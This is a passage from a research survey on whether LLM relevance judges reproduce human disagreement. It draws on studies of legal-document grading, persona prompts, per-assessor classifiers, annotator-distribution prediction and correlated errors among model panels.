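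Fröbe and colleagues (2025) found that LLM relevance assessors agree with one another more than with human assessors. *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed figures on the same question from a collection of 14,469 rules and orders published by Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. The collection's 46 queries come from frequent searches in the court's system, some of them reworded as fuller phrases.

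Four of the court's auditors independently graded about 20 documents for each query as irrelevant (0), partially relevant (1) or relevant (2). All four had helped curate the collection. They heard the grade definitions at a meeting, and the researchers told them to use their own judgment to interpret each query. The published data cover 812 query-document pairs.

The experts all gave the same grade to 54% of the pairs. Their grades differed by one on 28%. On the other 18% they differed by two, meaning one expert called the document relevant and another called it irrelevant. Most of the unanimous pairs were easy rejections, with 360 graded 0 by everyone. The experts disagreed on 375 of the remaining 452 pairs, or 83%, and unanimously chose the middle grade for only 11.

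Some of this disagreement comes from queries with several reasonable readings. One query was "regimento interno" (rules of procedure). The court and its training institute each have such rules, and later acts have amended both. One expert might accept all of these documents, another might give the amendments a 1, and a third might reject everything about the institute.

The researchers then had three models grade the same pairs: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4, a Brazilian model trained for Portuguese. They ran each model with two prompts, one for a grade alone and one for a short reason followed by a grade, for a total of six LLM judges. The table shows agreement as weighted kappa, which penalizes a two-grade difference four times as much as a one-grade difference.

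| Who is compared | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Two LLM judges | 0.63 to 0.91 |
| An expert and an LLM judge | 0.32 to 0.53 |

Some of the highest agreement values between LLM judges, from 0.82 to 0.91, come from comparing a model with itself under the other prompt. But even the two LLM judges that agreed least with each other agreed more than any LLM judge did with any expert. The same was true of the two experts who agreed least.

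Shared leniency explains part of this. The experts gave a grade of 0 to between 57% and 67% of their documents, while the LLM judges gave it to only 26% to 52%. Two lenient judges will tend to agree with each other and disagree with stricter people. But leniency can't be the whole explanation. With the simple prompt, DeepSeek's grades averaged only 0.08 above the experts' mean, yet the average gap between its grades and that mean, in either direction, was 0.46. Lowering all of its grades slightly would leave most of that gap in place.

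The models also had different information from the experts, who saw each document's title and summary and could open the full text. The models received only the text. This could have made the models resemble each other for reasons unrelated to their standards of relevance.

### Systematic differences between two models

Different models don't always agree this closely. In *When LLMs Disagree*, Ingram, Banerjee and Fox (2025) used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to filter 46,573 research abstracts. Search queries written by experts had matched the abstracts to three UN development goals, on poverty, health and energy. Both models used the same prompt at temperature 0 and classified each abstract by whether it made a meaningful contribution to the goal.

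They gave the same answer in 83.6% of cases, but kappa was only 0.467 because both accepted most of the abstracts (72.8%). Their raw agreement was highest (89.6%) and their kappa lowest (0.398) on the health goal.

Llama and Qwen disagreed on 16.4% of the abstracts, and their disagreements followed a pattern. On poverty, the abstracts that only Llama accepted more often used words such as "insurance" and "medicaid", while those that only Qwen accepted more often used "inequality", "tax" and "wealth". On energy, Llama's extra abstracts were more about power grids, computing and fusion, and Qwen's were more about battery chemistry. Ingram and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the words of a disputed abstract which model had accepted it. Given one abstract accepted only by Llama and one accepted only by Qwen, it would tell which was which more than 74% of the time, compared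 with 50% for guessing.

This is evidence that a model's preferences recur across many documents, which was the least supported step in the uniformity argument. A search team that chose Llama to filter energy research would get a somewhat different picture of the field from a team that chose Qwen. But nobody labelled these abstracts by hand, and two people might also differ in predictable ways, for example if one worked on grids and the other on batteries.

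The study gives no reason to think that the models' differences correspond to differences between people. A panel of models would produce a spread of labels for each document, and someone could easily mistake it for a distribution of human labels. Fernandes and colleagues' data would allow a direct check, because they contain labels from several models and several experts for the same documents. Their analysis does not compare the pairs that divided the models with those that divided the experts.

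### Whether the models' labels fall inside the experts' spread

Fernandes and colleagues checked how often a model's grade fell within the range of the experts' grades. If two experts gave a document a 0 and two gave it a 1, a model's grade of 0 or 1 counted as within the range. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the six LLM judges. The last column shows the rate for a judge that picked one of the three grades at random.

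| Experts' grades | Pairs | LLM judges inside the range | Random grades inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 360 | 48% to 77% | 33% |
| All 1 | 11 | 27% to 55% | 33% |
| All 2 | 66 | 71% to 86% | 33% |
| 0 and 1 | 135 | 59% to 87% | 67% |
| 1 and 2 | 90 | 82% to 100% | 67% |
| 0 and 2 | 150 | 100% | 100% |

Across all 812 pairs, the LLM judges' grades fell within the range of the experts' grades 68% to 83% of the time. This is weak evidence that a model recognises what makes people disagree. Any grade would fall within the range on the 150 pairs in the last row, and a judge that graded every document 1 would also be within it on all 225 pairs where the experts differed by one grade.

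The rows where a judge's grade could fall outside the experts' range are more informative. When the experts were split between 1 and 2, most of the LLM judges were within the range over 90% of the time. When the experts were split between 0 and 1, Sabiazinho-4 was within the range 59% and 64% of the time with its two prompts, slightly worse than random grades. A judge whose grades reflected the reasons for the experts' disagreement should do about equally well on both kinds of split. The difference looks more like leniency, which pushes a grade above a range of 0 to 1 but keeps it within a range of 1 to 2.

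The unanimous pairs give the clearest evidence that the models' labels fall outside the range of the experts' grades. All the experts who graded these pairs agreed, but the models gave a different grade to between 24% and 47% of them. With the simple prompt, GPT-5 mini gave a 1 or a 2 to 175 of the 360 documents that every expert had rejected. If the court used GPT-5 mini as a fifth assessor, the model would add disagreement about documents on which the experts had agreed.

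Some of these documents might have divided a larger group, since four people can agree by chance. A human baseline, measured as how often each expert's grade falls within the range of the other three, would show how much this matters. Fernandes and colleagues don't report this figure, but they have released the experts' individual grades, so others could calculate it.

The models did better at predicting how the experts as a group would rank search systems. The researchers averaged and rounded the experts' grades for each document, then used the results to rank 15 systems by nDCG@10. Rankings based on the LLM judges' labels had a tau of 0.81 to 0.92 with this reference ranking, while rankings based on each of the four experts' labels had taus of 0.94, 0.92, 0.54 and 0.54. Every LLM judge was therefore closer to the reference ranking than two of the experts were, even though the reference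 included those experts' own grades.

The two outlying experts had skipped 99 and 87 documents, so their low taus may partly reflect missing grades. Eight of the 15 systems were also versions of BM25 with slightly different settings, and small changes in the labels can easily reorder them. Still, someone who wants the average ranking might do better with one of these models than with a single expert. But using the six LLM judges in place of the four people would give a very different estimate of how much the ranking depends on the expert.

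### Testing whether a model can pass as one more assessor

The range check looks at one document at a time. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, instead ask whether replacing a person with a model changes how well a whole group agrees. They compare this to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human. Their procedure has four steps:

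1. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people who labelled the same items.
2. Replace one person's labels with the model's, and calculate alpha again. Repeat this for each person in turn.
3. Do the same for many random samples of the items, to see how much alpha varies by chance.
4. Test whether the average difference between the two alphas is small enough to ignore. The allowed difference is a fraction of the gap in alpha between two separate groups of people.

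The fourth step is an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the difference between the model and people is small. An ordinary significance test checks for evidence of a difference, so a model can appear to match people only because the study was too small or noisy to detect one. A model can fail the equivalence test by agreeing with people too much as well as too little, whereas it can pass the usual comparison by always giving the majority's label.

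He and colleagues wanted to include relevance judgments, but neither of the datasets they considered, a set of crowd-labelled documents and a set of re-judged documents from TREC-8, met their conditions. The test needs two separate groups of people and at least 80 items that two or more members of each group have labelled. They instead tested GPT-4o mini on film ratings and on crowd workers' judgments of whether politicians' statements about COVID-19 were true.

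| | Film ratings | Truth of statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with GPT-4o mini in place of one person | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels in place of one person | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average allowed difference | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Result for GPT-4o mini | Equivalent (p = 0.004) | Equivalence not shown (p = 0.155) |

GPT-4o mini failed the test on the statements although it changed alpha by only 0.002. The allowed difference varied widely between repetitions of the experiment, with a standard deviation of 0.030, so the test often allowed almost no change. The failure therefore doesn't show that the model disrupted the group. However, He and colleagues did find a difference in the labels themselves that barely affected alpha, as the model mostly chose the middle of the scale and avoided "true" and "false".

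The size of the groups is a more general problem. Replacing one person out of 19 changes only about a tenth of the pairs of people being compared, and He and colleagues show that the effect shrinks as the group grows. A model that removes all variety could therefore pass. In the earlier example where people split 6 to 4 on every passage, agreement corrected for chance was 0.04 between two people and 0.20 between a person and a judge that always gives the majority label. In a group of $n$ assessors, the judge is part of $2/n$ of the pairs, so replacing one person raises alpha to

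$$0.04 \times \left(1 - \frac{2}{n}\right) + 0.20 \times \frac{2}{n} = 0.04 + \frac{0.32}{n}$$

With three assessors, alpha rises by 0.107, which the test would probably detect. With 19, it rises by only 0.017, less than the difference of 0.025 allowed for the film ratings, so the judge could pass as a person despite never giving a minority answer.

The Brazilian legal collection seems to meet the conditions for He and colleagues' test, since the four experts can form two groups of two and at least 612 pairs have grades from all four. Every kappa between two experts was higher than every kappa between an expert and a model, so replacing any of the four experts with any of the six LLM judges would lower the group's average agreement. Whether the test would treat the drop as negligible depends on the allowed difference, but the drop would at least be visible in a group this small.

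### Asking a model to judge as someone else

If an LLM judge normally applies one standard, an obvious remedy is to ask it to take on different roles. Mohtadi and Mackenzie (2026), in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, tested how much this changes the labels. They used 54 queries from the 2020 Deep Learning track and 86 from TREC's 2024 RAG track. The default judge was UMBRELA, and each persona added one sentence to its prompt telling the model whom it was acting as. There were five roles:

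- Query-aligned: a person with a likely interest in the query.
- Domain expert: someone who works in the query's general field.
- Orthogonal: a person with little connection to the query.
- Evidence verification: an assessor who puts factual support and credible sources first.
- Global: a professional search quality rater who follows standard guidelines.

For the first three roles, software picked characters from two large sets of synthetic personas, one with short descriptions of people and one with lists of professional skills. For the query "should teachers notify parents about state testing?", the query-aligned character was a single parent campaigning for school reform because tests had stressed their child. The domain expert was a sociology professor who studied education, and the orthogonal character designed nightclub interiors. Three roles had two versions each and the other two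 had one, so each model judged under eight personas as well as the default.

The models were given summaries of about 80 tokens instead of the full passages to save money. Every judge received the same summaries, so the summaries can't explain the differences between personas. But they may leave out details that matter more to some kinds of reader than to others, which could make the personas look more alike.

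Labels assigned under a persona mostly stayed close to the default. When a persona changed a grade, it usually made the model a little stricter or more lenient and seldom reversed the judgment. Labels from the large Llama and Qwen models and GPT-4o mini changed least. The small models' labels changed more, and so did GPT-4o's, especially on the RAG queries.

Mohtadi and Mackenzie also measured whether each persona brought a model's labels closer to NIST's. The table shows the average change in weighted kappa per query compared with the same model's default, from the worst persona to the best.

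| Model | Deep Learning 2020 | RAG 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.080 to −0.043 | −0.116 to −0.072 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.012 to +0.013 | −0.007 to +0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.051 to +0.037 | −0.015 to +0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.163 to −0.102 | −0.079 to −0.047 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.024 to +0.039 | −0.014 to 0.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.193 to +0.023 | −0.173 to −0.008 |

All eight personas moved GPT-4o's labels further from the human labels on both collections. The shift was larger on the RAG queries, which leave more room for interpretation. No persona brought GPT-4o closer to NIST's labels on more than about a quarter of those queries. Llama 3.1 8B was the only other model that every persona made worse on both collections, and its ranking of search systems also became unreliable. On the 2020 queries, its tau with the human ranking was 0.90 by default but 0.63 to 0.85 with a persona.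 GPT-4o's tau stayed between 0.87 and 0.95, even though its labels had changed.

A persona that accurately represented a minority of searchers would often move labels away from those of NIST's single assessor, so the table doesn't establish that personas make labels less human. Telling a realistic minority view from a mistake would require actual parents, teachers and nightclub designers to grade the same passages. Mohtadi and Mackenzie had no such comparison, and they present personas as a way to test how sensitive an evaluation is to the judge's instructions.

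Their results give some reason to doubt that the models judged as the characters would. With Qwen 2.5 72B on the 2020 queries, the persona that most often improved agreement with NIST was an orthogonal one built from a list of unrelated skills, which improved it for 74% of the queries. With GPT-4o on the RAG queries, the unrelated characters with short descriptions gave the best ranking of systems, with a tau of 0.94 compared with 0.90 for the default. An unrelated persona, such as one who knows about nightclub interiors, shouldn't help a model judge passages about state testing. These gains look more like the unpredictable effects of rewording a prompt, which changed kappa by as much as 0.22 in the TREC-Robust experiment by Thomas and colleagues. Adding a sentence without a persona would have been a useful control.

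The model did all the judging at temperature 0, so each persona gave a passage one fixed grade. The spread across the eight personas shows how much changing the prompt can change the model's grades. The study does not show whether real assessors would differ as much, or on the same passages. The personas are still useful as a stress test, because a team could use them to find systems whose rank depends on the judge's standard, then pay several people to check those systems. On the 2020 collection, the systems whose ranks changed most were neural rankers, a broad group that also included the systems whose ranks changed most when Parry and colleagues replaced NIST's assessors with other people.

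### Learning one assessor's standard

A persona describes a type of assessor in a sentence. Researchers can also move a model off its default standard by showing it grades given by the particular person it is supposed to imitate.

New systems tested on old collections often find documents that nobody judged, and hiring someone else to judge them may introduce a different standard. To address this, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, trained a separate classifier for each topic on the grades of the one person who had judged it. They started from the re-ranker monoT5 and adjusted a small set of extra weights for each topic. Their aim was to "deliberately overfit to the judgment patterns of a single assessor", whereas machine learning researchers normally try to stop a model from learning the quirks of its training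 data.

Each classifier learned from 64 to 256 yes-or-no labels, though using more than 128 brought only small improvements. The researchers then simulated old collections by keeping the labels for documents that a few systems had found and letting the classifiers label the rest. With only three or four systems, the resulting rankings had a Spearman rank correlation of about 0.95 with those from the full human labels. The test covered only topics with enough relevant documents for the classifiers to learn from, at least 100 per topic in one collection and more than 50 in the other two.

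Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, needed far fewer labels. For each topic, they had Claude Opus 5.5 write three short programs that grade every document. For the Deep Learning queries, a program checks whether a passage is on the subject, whether it contains some answer, whether that answer is exact, and whether the passage is dedicated to the query. A fixed formula turns the results into a grade from 0 to 3. The final grade is the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down. The programs mostly search for words and phrases, and they run without further calls to an LLM.

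In one version of the method, the model also received 16 passages with NIST's grades, chosen to include every grade, before writing the programs. The table shows each judge's alpha with NIST on the passages whose labels none of the judges had received. The LLM judge is Claude Sonnet 5.5, which graded lists of passages, and the classifier is Gienapp and colleagues' method with 16 labels.

| Collection | Programs, no labels | Programs, 16 labels | LLM judge, no labels | LLM judge, 16 labels | Classifier, 16 labels |
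|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning 2019 | 0.613 | 0.756 | 0.559 | 0.626 | 0.706 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | 0.483 | 0.649 | 0.496 | 0.531 | 0.543 |
| Deep Learning 2021 | 0.653 | 0.750 | 0.635 | 0.713 | 0.665 |
| Deep Learning 2022 | 0.549 | 0.702 | 0.542 | 0.591 | 0.573 |
| Deep Learning 2023 | 0.490 | 0.607 | 0.538 | 0.604 | 0.493 |
| Robust04 | 0.392 | 0.424 | 0.482 | 0.473 | 0.131 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.508 | 0.626 | 0.679 | 0.678 | 0.506 |

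Agichtein and colleagues developed and piloted the method on the first three collections, where 16 labels raised the programs' alpha by 0.096 to 0.166. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The prompted LLM judge gained less from the same labels, 0.035 to 0.078. Some figures in the table come from single separate runs, so Agichtein and colleagues count differences of less than 0.04 from those figures as ties.

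With only 16 labels, the classifier did worse than the programs, especially on Robust04, where few documents are relevant and it judged far too many to be relevant. It does better in the setting Gienapp and colleagues designed it for. Agichtein and colleagues acknowledge that, with 64 to 256 labels, it agrees with NIST more than their programs do with 16.

They think the labels helped because written guidelines don't specify exactly where one grade ends and the next begins. One 2022 query was for an example of what a family advocate does. Programs written without labels mainly accepted passages that named family or parent advocates, and they rejected a passage about the duties of a child advocate that NIST's assessor had graded 2. The 16 labelled passages included some about victim advocates and nurse advocates, also graded 2, and the programs written with those labels also accepted the child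 advocate passage. The model could not have learned from the general definition of a 2 how broadly this assessor understood the term.

The Brazilian experts all heard the same three definitions but drew such boundaries differently. One graded 8% of the documents partially relevant and 25% relevant, while another graded 23% partially relevant and 15% relevant. Wherever a model given the same definitions puts the boundary, it will disagree with at least one of these experts.

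If a few examples can correct much of the disagreement between a judge and an assessor, the assessor must have applied some consistent standard that the judge lacked information about. That part of the disagreement didn't arise because the model couldn't understand the passage, or because the assessor was careless, since random mistakes on 16 passages wouldn't help anyone predict the grades of hundreds of others. A second human assessor would lack the same information, which may be one reason why people who follow the same guidelines agree so poorly.

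The model may have learned something about the topic that most people would accept, such as that child advocates work with families, rather than the assessor's personal standard. Researchers could test this by giving the model 16 grades from a different person and checking whether it still gets closer to the first assessor. If it does, the grades mainly convey shared knowledge of the topic, but if it moves toward the second person instead, they convey an individual standard. Neither study tried this, though the individual grades in the Brazilian collection would make it possible.

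The gain is also less useful in practice because Agichtein and colleagues picked example passages from every grade, which requires knowing the grades in advance. When they instead used the top three passages from a BM25 ranking, which an assessor could easily label first, alpha changed by at most 0.031, and the change could have been due to chance. An assessor may therefore have to read many more than 16 passages to find a useful set.

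Both methods give each document one label, so they don't reproduce disagreement about it. But they avoid applying a single standard to the whole collection. The judge learns from a different person on each topic, so it applies the panel's mix of standards to documents those people never read. To represent disagreement on the same document, researchers would need to train judges on several people's grades for the same topic and keep the labels separate. With 16 labels per person, ten people would have to supply 160 labels per topic, about half as many as the 332 passages in an average pool in TREC's 2024 trial.

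## Evidence on disagreement from other labelling tasks

Datasets for tasks such as detecting hate speech or naming the emotion in a text often keep several people's labels for each item, and a few keep a hundred. Researchers can therefore compare a model's predictions with the spread of human labels, which few relevance collections allow. The results apply only partly to relevance, because people disagree for different reasons in these tasks than they do when judging relevance. Two readers may judge an insult differently because of their backgrounds, whereas assessors of search results often differ because a short query does not make the searcher's purpose clear.

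### Measuring the match with a human label distribution

Let $p_d$ be the share of people who give item $d$ a positive label, and $\hat{p}_d$ the share that a model predicts. The variance of the human labels is $p_d(1-p_d)$, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 when people split evenly. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compare models with people on two measures:

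- Variance correlation is the correlation, across all items, between the variance of the human labels and the variance that the model predicts. It is high when the model expects disagreement on the items that divide people.
- Distance is the average of $|p_d - \hat{p}_d|$ over all items. It is low when the predicted shares are close to the real ones.

Suppose 20% of people would accept a passage and the model predicts 80%. The variance is 0.16 in both cases, so the first measure gives a perfect match, even though the model predicts the wrong majority view. The distance between the two proportions is 0.6, which shows the error.

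Distance can also mislead, by favouring a model that ranks the passages wrongly. Suppose 33% of people accept one passage and 40% accept another. A model that predicts 40% and 33% is off by 7 percentage points on average, but it is wrong about which passage is more contested. A model that predicts 15% and 40% gets the order right but is off by 9 points on average. Neither measure tests whether a model can predict which kinds of people hold which view.

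### Asking a model how people would divide

Ni and colleagues used five datasets covering hate speech, three groups of emotions, and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They gave each model the annotators' guidelines and told it to consider possible disagreement. In one condition, the model estimated the share of annotators who would label the item positive. In the other, it generated the most likely label ten times, with some randomness, and the researchers counted the answers.

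Having the model state the share gave a better variance correlation than counting its repeated answers in 95% of comparisons, but counting usually predicted the majority label better. The method that best predicts the majority label may therefore be a poor choice for studying disagreement.

Ni and colleagues mainly tested whether reasoning helps. They compared ordinary chat models, with and without an instruction to reason in writing first, to models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The models came in five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The table shows the average distance across these sizes, on 200 items per dataset that had clearly divided the annotators. The last column shows ModernBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on human label shares.

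| Dataset | Chat model, immediate answer | Chat model, written reasoning | Model trained to reason | Small model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.094 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.148 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.153 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.138 |

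On these items, the models trained to reason came closer to the human shares than their chat counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues conclude that this training makes models worse at predicting disagreement. The table is less one-sided, since the reasoning-trained models beat the immediate answers on four of the five datasets. It shows more clearly that written reasoning helped the chat models.

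None of the large models did well in absolute terms. The minority share on each of these items was between a third and a half, so a judge that always answered "half" would be off by at most 0.17. Every large model's average error was larger than that, which suggests they often predicted far more agreement than there was. Always answering "half" would not help find contested items, but the large models weren't very good at that either. On 1,000 randomly chosen items per dataset, their average variance correlation was between 0.10 and 0.37, and the type of reasoning made little difference.

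Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which a chat model and a reasoning model gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat model accounted for people's different backgrounds. A relevance prompt that consists mostly of grade definitions might encourage the same assumption.

Of the five datasets, helpfulness is probably the closest to relevance. The large models' average variance correlation on it was only 0.14 to 0.18, and the small trained models scored no more than 0.02. Much of the disagreement in that dataset may be impossible to predict from the text. Disagreement about relevance may be easier to predict in one respect, because it is often clear from a query's wording that it is ambiguous.

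### The spread of one model's answers

Instead of asking for a prediction, researchers can look at how much the answers vary. Variation can come from several sources:

- Repeated runs of one model vary because the model chooses its words partly at random.
- Different models vary because their developers trained them differently.
- Different people vary because they want different things, know different things and have different standards.

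A model's labels can vary a great deal between repeated runs. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha between a model's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, the figures fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time.

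People comparing the same chatbots had an alpha of 0.48 with each other. Llama's judgments were therefore less consistent with each other than two people's were, and Qwen's were more consistent. Even a model with an alpha of exactly 0.48 might give inconsistent judgments on conversations that everybody judged alike.

Turning off the randomness makes a model consistent, and most of the relevance judges described so far ran that way. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that this lowered accuracy on the summaries by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the ordinary variation between runs. Taking the majority label from three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points but discarded the differences between them.

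A more direct approach is to read the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible grade before it outputs one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) did this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They correlated the spread of each model's probabilities with the spread of human ratings. On 961 pairs of chatbot answers, each compared by several people, the rank correlation was 0.19 to 0.27 for GPT-4o and −0.04 to 0.24 for Llama, depending on the prompt.

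On another 1,000 answers, which people had rated for five qualities, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.36 for correctness, 0.32 for coherence and 0.24 for helpfulness, but practically zero for complexity and verbosity. So the probabilities contain some information about human disagreement, but not much, and the amount depends on what the model is rating.

Asking the model to explain its judgment first narrowed the spread. When GPT-4o scored single answers, the average standard deviation of its judgment fell from 0.116 to 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is compatible with Ni and colleagues' finding that written reasoning helps, because their models reasoned about how other people would label an item, while these reasoned towards their own verdict.

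A search team with access to the model's probabilities could read those for each relevance grade with almost no extra work, as LARA does. But with correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, the probabilities would identify contested documents only roughly.

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested repeated answers on a larger scale. Four models labelled 2,000 Reddit comments, each of which three to five people had labelled, using 28 categories (27 emotions and neutral). Each model labelled every comment ten times at each of four temperatures. Because there were so many categories, the researchers measured the spread of labels by entropy, which is 0 when all labels match and increases as they spread across categories. They measured the difference between human and model distributions by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical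 distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common.

The correlation between human and model entropy was 0.20 to 0.24 for the four models, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa, a small model trained on human labels from the same dataset. The divergence was 0.45 to 0.59 for the four models and 0.30 for RoBERTa. Only a few people labelled each comment, so the human distributions are rough, which limits how well any model can do. But RoBERTa's results show that the four models were still well short of what was possible.

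The paper's title makes the models' labels sound better than they are. Even on comments where every annotator chose the same emotion, the four models' divergence was 0.31 to 0.56, against 0.10 for RoBERTa. The four models did best on emotions that people tend to name outright, such as gratitude, and badly on ones that readers have to infer. LLM relevance judges may have a similar problem when a passage answers the query without repeating its words.

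Raising the temperature brought all four models' distributions closer to the human ones. But for GPT-5.4 mini, the entropy correlation stayed at about 0.21 at every temperature. So more randomness can make the distribution of a model's answers more like a group's without improving how well it predicts which items people disagree on.

### Whether models disagree where people do

The strongest evidence that models do reflect human disagreement comes from comparing many models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) used one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 political science studies. The tasks included deciding whether a text concerns gun control or contains moral rhetoric. For each task, 13 models and the paper's three authors labelled the same 100 texts using the same instructions. The three authors didn't discuss the texts with each other.

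On the seven tasks where the coders agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha with the coders between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the coders' alpha was 0.28, and the same models' alphas with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. These models therefore agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a judge that always gives the majority label can agree with them this well too.

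The researchers then looked at individual texts and found that, on the first group of tasks, the models matched the third coder 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, but only 66% when those two disagreed. A judge with no variation would produce this gap too, because nobody can reliably match one person's label on a text that splits opinion.

Disagreement among the models is better evidence. Nakamura and colleagues measured it for each text as $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answered yes. The average was 0.075 on texts where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. A value of 0.25 corresponds to about two of the 13 models dissenting. On the other group of tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. For most models, small changes to the prompt also altered labels more often on the texts that divided the coders.

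A separate group of 165 crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models, even though they agreed with the coders less than the models did. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on some habit of three coders from one university.

In two other labelling tasks, LLMs disagreed or expressed uncertainty more often where people disagreed. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people disagreed about whether an answer to a riddle was correct in 27% of cases where two LLM judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate where the judges agreed. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answered questions about court opinions and could reply that the answer was hard to say. They gave that reply more often when three human annotators had disagreed on the question.

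These results are good evidence that disagreement among models can help find contested items, but weaker evidence that it can replace human labels. In *CulturalRiddles*, people still agreed in 73% of the cases that divided the judges. In the political science study, a split among three coders is always two to one, which scores 0.44 on the same measure, so the models were less divided than the coders. Having only three coders exaggerates the typical split, and three are too few to show whether the models split in the right proportions.

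*Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) reports contrary evidence, as agreement between models and people was worse than chance on ambiguous arguments. Models can evidently follow a consistent pattern of their own where people are unsure.

Ambiguity also means something different in the political science tasks than in relevance assessment. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one set of instructions with clearer definitions and rules, the coders' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models improved to nearly the same level. For a researcher measuring a political concept, vague instructions are a defect. Stricter grade definitions could also raise agreement among relevance assessors, but searchers would still want different things from the same query.

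The method would be easy to try on relevance. Several models could grade a pool of passages, and people could then grade two samples from it, one where the models' grades differed and one where they matched.

### Why several models are not several people

A panel of models disagrees most on some of the same items that people do, but its members are still too similar to each other. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B mark 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language. Human experts had scored the same reviews from 1 to 10 on nine criteria. People almost always agreed more with each other than with a model. The models also agreed more with each other than with people in virtually all comparisons, and the difference was larger than it was for people.

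That matches the pattern among the Brazilian auditors and LLM judges. The two results support each other because essay markers, like relevance assessors, apply written criteria and still differ in strictness. The essay models ran at temperature 0, and some comparisons were between versions of one model given the criteria in different ways, which raises the models' apparent agreement.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent opinion a panel contains. His main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and each item had labels from 100 people. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 items, and he counted a label as an error if it differed from the human majority. If $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two models' errors, the effective number of independent votes among $k$ models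 is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

The average correlation between the nine models was 0.391, so together they were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models would never raise the number above 2.6. On three datasets, the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators.

Some of this correlation could come from counting every minority answer as an error, because all the models would tend to miss the majority answer on items that divided people evenly. Kohli tested this by grouping the items into three broad levels of human disagreement and shuffling each model's errors within each level. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so most of the original correlation comes from the models making the same choices on the same items, beyond what these levels can explain. All nine models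 agreed on 319 items, but their answer differed from the human majority's on 9% of them.

How strongly the judges' errors correlate varies with the panel. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more correlation among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Replacing a panel's weaker models with more accurate ones may therefore make its errors more correlated.

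Personas seem to add little variation. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) prompted models to imitate particular experts, using the experts' own writing and dissertations, but the outputs differed relatively little. Models from different providers varied much more, so the study used six of them to decide which items experts should review. Using models this way is sensible for relevance assessment too, since people make the final decisions.

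### What repeated human labels add

The small models trained on human labels did better than the much larger prompted ones in most of these comparisons, including all three groups of emotions in Ni and colleagues' study. A modest amount of human data can also improve a prompted model. Inoshita and colleagues adjusted each model's emotion frequencies to fit human labels, which reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three of the four models. All of them still had much higher divergence than RoBERTa.

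Training a small model this way takes thousands of items with several labels each. In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied an approach that needs fewer human labels, on the same kind of sentence-pair task as Kohli's. A model is given a few human labels for an item, with a reason for each, and estimates how a large group's labels would be divided. They found that a model can also write the reasons, but people still have to supply the labels.

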